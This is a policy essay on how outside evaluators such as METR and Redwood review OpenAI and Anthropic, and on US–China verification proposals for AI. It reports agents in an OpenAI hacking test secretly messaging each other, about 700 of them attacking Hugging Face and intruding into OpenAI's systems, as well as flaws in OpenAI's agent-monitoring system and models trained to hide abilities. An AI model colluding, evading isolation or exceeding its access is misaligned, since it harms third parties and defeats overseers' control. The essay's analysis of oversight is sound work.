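The rules on conversations with staff are especially important because employees often know about concealed faults that documents don't mention. Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

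This is reasonable protection against gossip, because an engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story. But the more OpenAI wants to hide something, the less likely it is to confirm it. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused will know that an employee said something relevant but not what, and OpenAI might have refused for an innocent reason.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An engineer who had noticed a problem that her managers were ignoring therefore couldn't discuss it in substance with Apollo without OpenAI being told. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

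Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read those messages would depend much less on which employees were willing to talk.

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the summer's most serious security incident, which outside researchers had also examined. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

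The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and he called the stated reason a pretext. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

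OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a note in which OpenAI's research leaders say an investigation found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information. They say the breach went beyond what the three had described in their open letter, but they did not explain what else had happened. They also say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

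An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. If the three did hand over confidential files, most companies would have dismissed them too. But an employee deciding how much to tell an embedded evaluator doesn't know who is right either, and may decide it is safer to say little. A list of approved topics and people can help by making clear what is allowed. Anthropic's rule, that staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague except about a few named subjects, is just as clear and much less restrictive.

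### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The incident that two of the dismissed researchers had worked on also led to the fullest public account of how a company can influence its evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test with AI agents it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate on its premises. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

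OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and their continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI gave reasons for both dates, but the investigators could not confirm that the trouble began on 26 June.

The parties also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before, in a description of what an independent investigation should cover. OpenAI asked for the other, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That is a fair question, though a yes would spread some of the blame. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would be effective. OpenAI initially offered two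 days for the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

The investigators also did not ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, because that was out of scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove this, but a reader of the August report could not have known whether to expect two such incidents or 80.

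The planned two days became six, over three visits. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this material in their drafts. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts. A report written after two days, as planned, would have used roughly a fifth of that evidence, selected by OpenAI.

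There is no sign that OpenAI withheld the rest on purpose. Its own investigation was still going on, and there was an enormous amount of material. The extra visits count slightly in its favour, because a company with something to hide could easily have ended them after two days. But they too depended on invitations that OpenAI could have chosen not to make.

To check the company's claim that the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to an agent in the transcripts. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, although the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, nor could they question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted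 it.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from what they flag in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

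In a footnote, the investigators explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their substantive conclusions and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

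Collegial capture is usually hard to document, but here the reviewers described some of it themselves. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The footnote doesn't mention a threat. The reviewers wanted the public to keep getting this kind of information, so even an unselfish reviewer can have a reason to go easy on a host. The report's facts and numbers are probably more trustworthy than its tone or emphasis. The admission is also a reason to trust the reviewers, since they could have left it out.

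### Reports published since

On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot embedded evaluation at OpenAI, which had run from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

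The pilot worked well as a way to improve practice. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards. The terms were poorly suited to reassuring outsiders. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They also had not verified the fixes.

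A report on Anthropic followed on 5 November. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and that it invited METR to examine the claim. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

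METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, also one of the Hugging Face investigators, said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

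Anthropic asked METR to check a reassuring statement it had made, and METR published an estimate that cast serious doubt on the statement. This is some of the best evidence that an invited evaluator will contradict its host.

However, most of the evidence behind the estimate was not published. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that "we redacted a lot". In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks.

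McCandlish may be right about the danger, but a reader abroad has little information for judging whether METR's estimate is sound. METR's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret some of the data. McCandlish also said that this project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The project therefore doesn't show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction right it announced in October.

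A suspicious reader might also ask whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. News that its models were improving twice as fast would alarm people who worry about safety, but it might please investors. The report is a poor advertisement, since METR gave a wide range and admitted doubt. METR is also funded by donations and accepts no fees. But an adverse finding is most convincing when the host has nothing to gain from it, and Anthropic may have had something to gain.

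### How far this goes beyond earlier reviews

Outside access to AI companies has improved quickly. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it said it had used public evidence, along with internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic provided. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), it could also read the full text of such a report and judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

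In another review that spring, METR (2026) published both its original opinion and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to Anthropic's report. Outsiders could therefore see what the company was expected to correct, which they could never see from INPO's reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models, but METR could disclose non-public information about a company only with that company's approval.

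Desks, company computers and months of contact with employees go far beyond any of this, and also beyond what an OSART team gets. To hide a serious fault from METR's six people, a company would have to keep it out of the systems they can search and rely on every employee who knew about it to stay silent. That should make it less likely that a company hiding a fault gets a clean report. Nobody has measured how much less likely, and the effect should be smaller at OpenAI, where the company approves the conversations.

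Anthropic's terms could therefore reassure an American reader who thinks METR is competent and honest. The evaluators would still face the pressures described in the Hugging Face report, but so would anyone who depended on an invitation.

### What a foreign government would still have to trust

A favourable report on Anthropic would reassure a Chinese official only if the official believed that the company had shown METR everything important. Architecture is off limits, and a company could keep a sensitive project on separate systems with separate staff. The official would probably worry most about work for the American military or intelligence agencies. The published terms do not guarantee METR access to classified work, and a report on the rest of the company would not settle that worry.

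The official would also have to trust METR. METR has published unwelcome findings, but it is an American organisation whose researchers belong to the same small professional world as the people they assess. Where Anthropic has removed the evidence, the official can't repeat the analysis and has to decide whether to believe METR. At Fukushima, by contrast, Chinese laboratories measured the water themselves.

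Adding a Chinese expert to the team would help, but it looks unlikely. The companies already fear that American evaluators will carry secrets to American competitors, and the US government has restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

Even a foreign reader who trusted both Anthropic and METR would have to consider that the White House could ask a company to keep something from its evaluators, as it reportedly did with Britain's AISI, or to redact a passage for national security reasons. METR could publicly object to a redaction it thought unjustified, but only if it knew about the material.

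These doubts apply mainly to favourable reports. If METR reported that Anthropic had ignored a dangerous fault, a Chinese reader could take that seriously, because the company, its evaluator and the American government would all have had reasons not to disclose it. Embedded evaluators may therefore be useful to a rival as a source of warnings, even if the rival gives little weight to their praise.

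## Proposals for AI reviews that a rival state could credit

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, and they expect to compare testing methods. None of this lets either government examine the other's models. Researchers have proposed arrangements that would, but under most of them a visitor who can find a hidden danger can usually learn other secrets too.

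### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of talks in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). At the summit that followed, their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government uses "AI", although the White House had claimed that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

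Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announcement doesn't define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments still had to settle the incident channel's details on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

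The Shenzhen meeting that day produced little that anyone could check. No written statement from the talks includes the leaders' understanding about military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In a single interview, Bessent said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, but also that the rule concerned major operations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that a commander might have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, and that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. When an interviewer asked Trump what minimum safeguards he and Xi had in mind, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian news site Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit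 ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unlikely to lead to inspections soon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in September that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

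### Sharing methods and reporting incidents

Exchanging testing methods could still make both countries safer. If Chinese researchers find a better way to test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, American testers can use it on American models. Both countries would benefit, because a virus released in either could reach the other.

But a description of a test doesn't include its results. A government whose models had failed could explain its methods as fully as one whose models had passed, so a rival would learn little about the results from its willingness to share them (the news is close to neutral in Milgrom's sense). Sharing methods could even make later reviews less convincing, because a dishonest developer would know which tests to prepare its models for.

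The incident channel is a more promising source of assurance. A government embarrasses itself by reporting a serious failure in one of its laboratories, so the other side has reason to believe the report. Silence is harder to interpret, because there may have been no incident or the government may have missed one.

A rival can learn something from silence if it has another way to find out about incidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Suppose American intelligence independently learned of ten serious AI incidents in China, eight of which China had reported. American officials could reasonably guess that China was also reporting most of the incidents their intelligence had missed. That guess would be too generous if China reported only what it thought they already knew. AI incidents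 also don't release radiation that other countries can detect, so a rival may have few independent cases to compare.

### Grading how hard the auditors looked

"Independent audit" can mean anything from a few days of testing to months inside the company, which makes it hard for a foreign reader to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. Miles Brundage formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes them. At the lowest level, auditors would examine particular systems for a limited time, much like the outside tests that companies already commission. At the highest, they would check continuously, with enough access to catch a company that was actively trying to deceive them. That level is meant to be strong enough to support an international agreement.

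The scale would help with American audits that are already planned. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies signing the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. A Chinese reader will want to know whether that auditor spends a week with documents the company picked or can search its systems for months.

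The higher levels would be expensive and would require the company to give up a great deal of privacy, since auditors would need to see unreleased models and internal records for as long as the assurance was supposed to last. They would also require methods that don't yet exist, because nobody has shown that auditors can reliably detect determined deception by a leading AI developer.

For a rival, the most serious objection is that the scale describes the effort behind a clean report, while the rival needs to know how often a host that is hiding something would get one. A higher level is a reason for more confidence, but it's hard to say how much more until researchers measure this rate for each level, perhaps by planting faults. A high level would also do little to reassure a rival that believed the auditors' own government could tell them to keep quiet.

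### Checking compliance with an agreement

Other proposals start from a treaty instead of a company. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse even a useful agreement if they can't find out whether the others are keeping it, so they examine how states could verify each of several possible agreements.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule about conduct, under which a developer may release a powerful model widely only after it has evaluated the risks to international security and judged them manageable. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects. Three use technical monitoring of the chips, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Evidence from people is particularly useful for a rule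 like this, because a record of computing activity might show that a test took place, but an employee could say that managers had ignored the result.

With several methods in place, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and worked independently, together they would have about a 66% chance. But the methods that depend on people might not be independent. A government that imprisons anyone who speaks to foreign verifiers can weaken all three at once, which might reduce the chance of exposure to almost zero. In both China and the United States, an engineer who gave a foreign official details of a sensitive AI project could face prosecution for spying.

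A treaty could require each state to protect employees who report violations. The host would lose some control over its secrets, because employees would decide for themselves what counted as a violation worth reporting. A distrustful state would also suspect its rival of using the programme to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology for the other methods still needs to be developed and tested, so at first a treaty might have to rely on people more than its designers would like.

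### Letting the rival take part

A simpler proposal is to put the rival's experts on the review team. They could ask the questions that worry their government, see how their colleagues reached their conclusions and record a dissent. Chinese scientists collected their own samples at Fukushima, which removed one reason for China to doubt the results. Lithuania's regulator supplied experts to the stress test in Belarus.

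The same openness would be far riskier in an AI company, because a capable engineer could learn a valuable training technique from a short conversation and use it at home. The American government is working hard to prevent this kind of transfer. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

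The rival could instead nominate experts from countries that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore or Switzerland. The host could strike a few names from the list but not add any. This would reduce the danger of espionage, though the rival's government would have to trust experts who might not tell it everything they had seen.

The two governments could also design a test together and run it on the host's premises. Experts from both countries would agree on the questions and on what counted as a dangerous answer. The host's staff would run the model on the host's computers while the visitors watched, and only the agreed result would leave the building.

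A good precedent comes from the Cold War. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a nuclear test in Nevada, and the following month American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The governments then negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The visits were by invitation, but each side had helped design the experiment and took its own measurements.

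It would be harder to know what an AI test had measured. An explosion shakes the ground whatever its owner wants, but a developer can train a model to hide an ability, or show the visitors a safer model than the one it uses. Cryptography can make such a swap harder to hide. Before the visitors choose their questions, the host could publish a hash of the model's weights, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but almost any change to them would produce a different code. If the visitors could later compute the code for the model in use, they could confirm that it was the one they had tested. They still wouldn't know whether the host had another model that it never mentioned.

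The test questions are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain knowledge that neither government wants to give the other. The governments would probably have to start with questions based on published science, which would reveal less about the most dangerous abilities.

### Invitations that are hard to withdraw

The host could also give up some control by issuing a standing invitation and letting the reviewers choose the date. Suppose a rival could pick three of a country's 12 leading AI laboratories each year and visit them at a week's notice. If it picked at random, a laboratory with a hidden fault would have a 25% chance of a visit in any year and a 58% chance over three years. The visits could reveal only faults that the laboratory couldn't hide within a week, such as a missing security team or years of unexplained gaps in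 its incident records. The host would have to keep every laboratory ready for outsiders, and a visit might interrupt work just before an important release.

More than 100 states have issued standing invitations to the independent human rights experts whom the UN appoints. The main weakness of these invitations is that the experts still have to arrange each visit with the government. A state that faces no penalty can keep the good publicity of an invitation while finding a reason to postpone every visit. Iran issued its invitation in 2002 but received none of these experts between 2005 and 2022.

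Even so, a promise to host reviews makes a refusal easier to interpret. A rival learns little from the silence of a state that has never offered to host one. But if the state has promised to accept three visits a year and then turns away the first team that picks a particular laboratory, the rival has more reason to wonder about that laboratory. The state could make a refusal more informative by agreeing beforehand on the few acceptable reasons for a delay and letting a neutral body announce every refusal.

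### A task force that certifies governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a body that borrows from the Financial Action Task Force. It would certify countries instead of companies or models, by checking whether each government's oversight of AI met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Importers would play the role that banks play when they react to the Task Force's grey list.

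Having foreign assessors review a state's AI regulator would expose fewer technical secrets than most of the other proposals. The assessors would mainly need to know whether the regulator had legal powers, a record of using them and enough skilled staff, which they could learn without examining a model. But the host would have to let foreigners judge its laws, and a poor result could shut its companies out of valuable markets.

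But a sound regulator is only indirect evidence about a particular laboratory, and assessors can misjudge a regulator, as the IAEA team arguably did in Japan in 2007. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, not the military systems a rival may fear most.

The bigger problem is that the threat might not work on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The FATF's penalties fall mainly on smaller economies, and few governments could afford to ban Chinese or American goods because an assessor had judged the country's AI regulator to be weak. Trump's opposition to global regulation is another obstacle. Certification might begin among middle-sized countries that want access to one another's markets, but that would do little to reassure the United States about China.

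### Why states refuse revealing access

Coe and Vaynman (2020) offer a general explanation for this kind of difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons, which states seldom make even though they could often save money and reduce danger by doing so. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no form of monitoring does both.

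An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI agreement is worth ten points to the host, and the host's rival will sign only if it expects to detect at least half of all violations.

| Access the host might grant | Violations the rival would detect | Cost to the host of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 10% | 1 point |
| Supervised tests of models the host chooses | 35% | 6 points |
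| Free access to laboratories and staff | 80% | 25 points |

The host would agree to published reports or supervised tests, but neither would satisfy the rival. Free access would satisfy the rival, but the host would lose more from it than the agreement was worth. The negotiations would therefore fail even if both governments were honest and wanted a deal. A new method that detected 55% of violations, with a loss of eight points, would make an agreement possible. This is a good reason to develop better ways of checking before anyone drafts a treaty.

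One case that Coe and Vaynman examine is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had wide powers to look for banned weapons, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and other governments took this as a sign of guilt. Iraq also had reason to fear the inspections themselves, because information about Saddam Hussein's guards and movements could help his enemies kill him. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had run weapons programmes earlier, but its obstruction was weaker evidence about its current weapons than many outsiders believed.

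Some arms agreements have succeeded because states could count large weapons, such as missile silos, from satellites without learning much about how they worked. AI is harder to verify this way. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation becomes harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely. It also becomes harder when the technology is closely connected with a state's other activities, because a close look reveals more. Both are true of a general AI model that a company sells to offices and an army uses for planning.

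### Whether a body that keeps secrets could see more

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) gives some reason for optimism. Governments often withhold intelligence about another state's violations because sharing it would reveal how they got it. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can obtain more of this intelligence if it can analyse it and keep it confidential. They tested this on the IAEA, which strengthened its protection of intelligence after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. They found that states then shared more intelligence with the IAEA and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

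An AI body with good security could receive evidence that governments would never publish. A Chinese official might give it a report that an American laboratory had lost control of an agent, and the body could ask the laboratory for its records without revealing the source. Developers might also report details of their own accidents. Carnegie and Carson's book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to commercial secrets in trade and investment disputes, which are closer to what an AI company would protect.

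The IAEA result doesn't automatically apply to AI. The agency could follow up a tip because its inspectors already had legal rights of entry, while a new AI body might have to ask the accused laboratory for an invitation. Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with the best intelligence would gain influence over the investigation, because they could choose which rival's violations to report. If the body reported no serious fault, outsiders would have to take its word. The United States and China would each want enough of their own people inside the body to trust its findings, but would worry about what information the other's people were taking home.

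Nuclear engineers have tried to protect secrets during inspections with instruments that hide their measurements from the inspectors. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing a way to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. The instrument would measure the plutonium but show the inspector only a green or red light. Each side still had to trust the instrument. The host feared that it might leak the measurements, and the inspectors feared that the host might have rigged it. The project ended in 2002 without bringing the instrument into regular use.

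### Weights, training methods and test results

Model weights are the hardest thing to share, because a rival with a stolen copy could run the model immediately and the owner could never get it back. Reviewers can often work without a copy by sending questions to a model that stays on the host's computers and taking away only an agreed result, although they lose some of the tests that are possible with the weights themselves. American testers can already study the Chinese models whose weights are public, but China has no equivalent access to the leading American models. Beijing might therefore want something extra in return for giving access to unpublished Chinese models.

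Training methods create a sharper conflict between openness and security. Records of how a company trained a model can show whether it coached the model to pass safety tests or ignored warnings from its staff, but they may also explain how to build a better model. Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of METR's best evidence about the company's pace of research. A trusted body could read the full records and answer a few questions both governments agreed on, such as whether the company tested a model before using it internally. But its experts would remember the techniques they read about, and a green light can't replace an expert in judging whether a manager ignored a warning.

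A state can easily keep the details of tests for dangerous abilities secret by reporting only whether a model is below an agreed limit. This reveals much less than an exact score and the answers behind it, which might help a rival build a weapon or plan a defence. Such reporting seems most feasible for biological weapons, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have them and both have promised not to make them. It seems less feasible for cyber attacks, which both governments use. An American model's ability to break into Chinese networks is a danger to Beijing but may be an asset to Washington, which would have little reason to report it. The White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers while it checked its own systems, so it would be unlikely to give Chinese testers those results first.

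Evidence about a company's conduct often reveals fewer secrets than evidence about its models. A confidential body could check the date of a safety test, who approved a release, or how long managers took to respond to a warning, without learning how the model works. A dishonest company could still falsify those records, but it would have to keep them consistent with many employees' emails and memories. These checks could start with the planned incident channel. If each report included a short timeline that a trusted third party could compare with the company's records, the other government would have more than a promise that the problem was under control.
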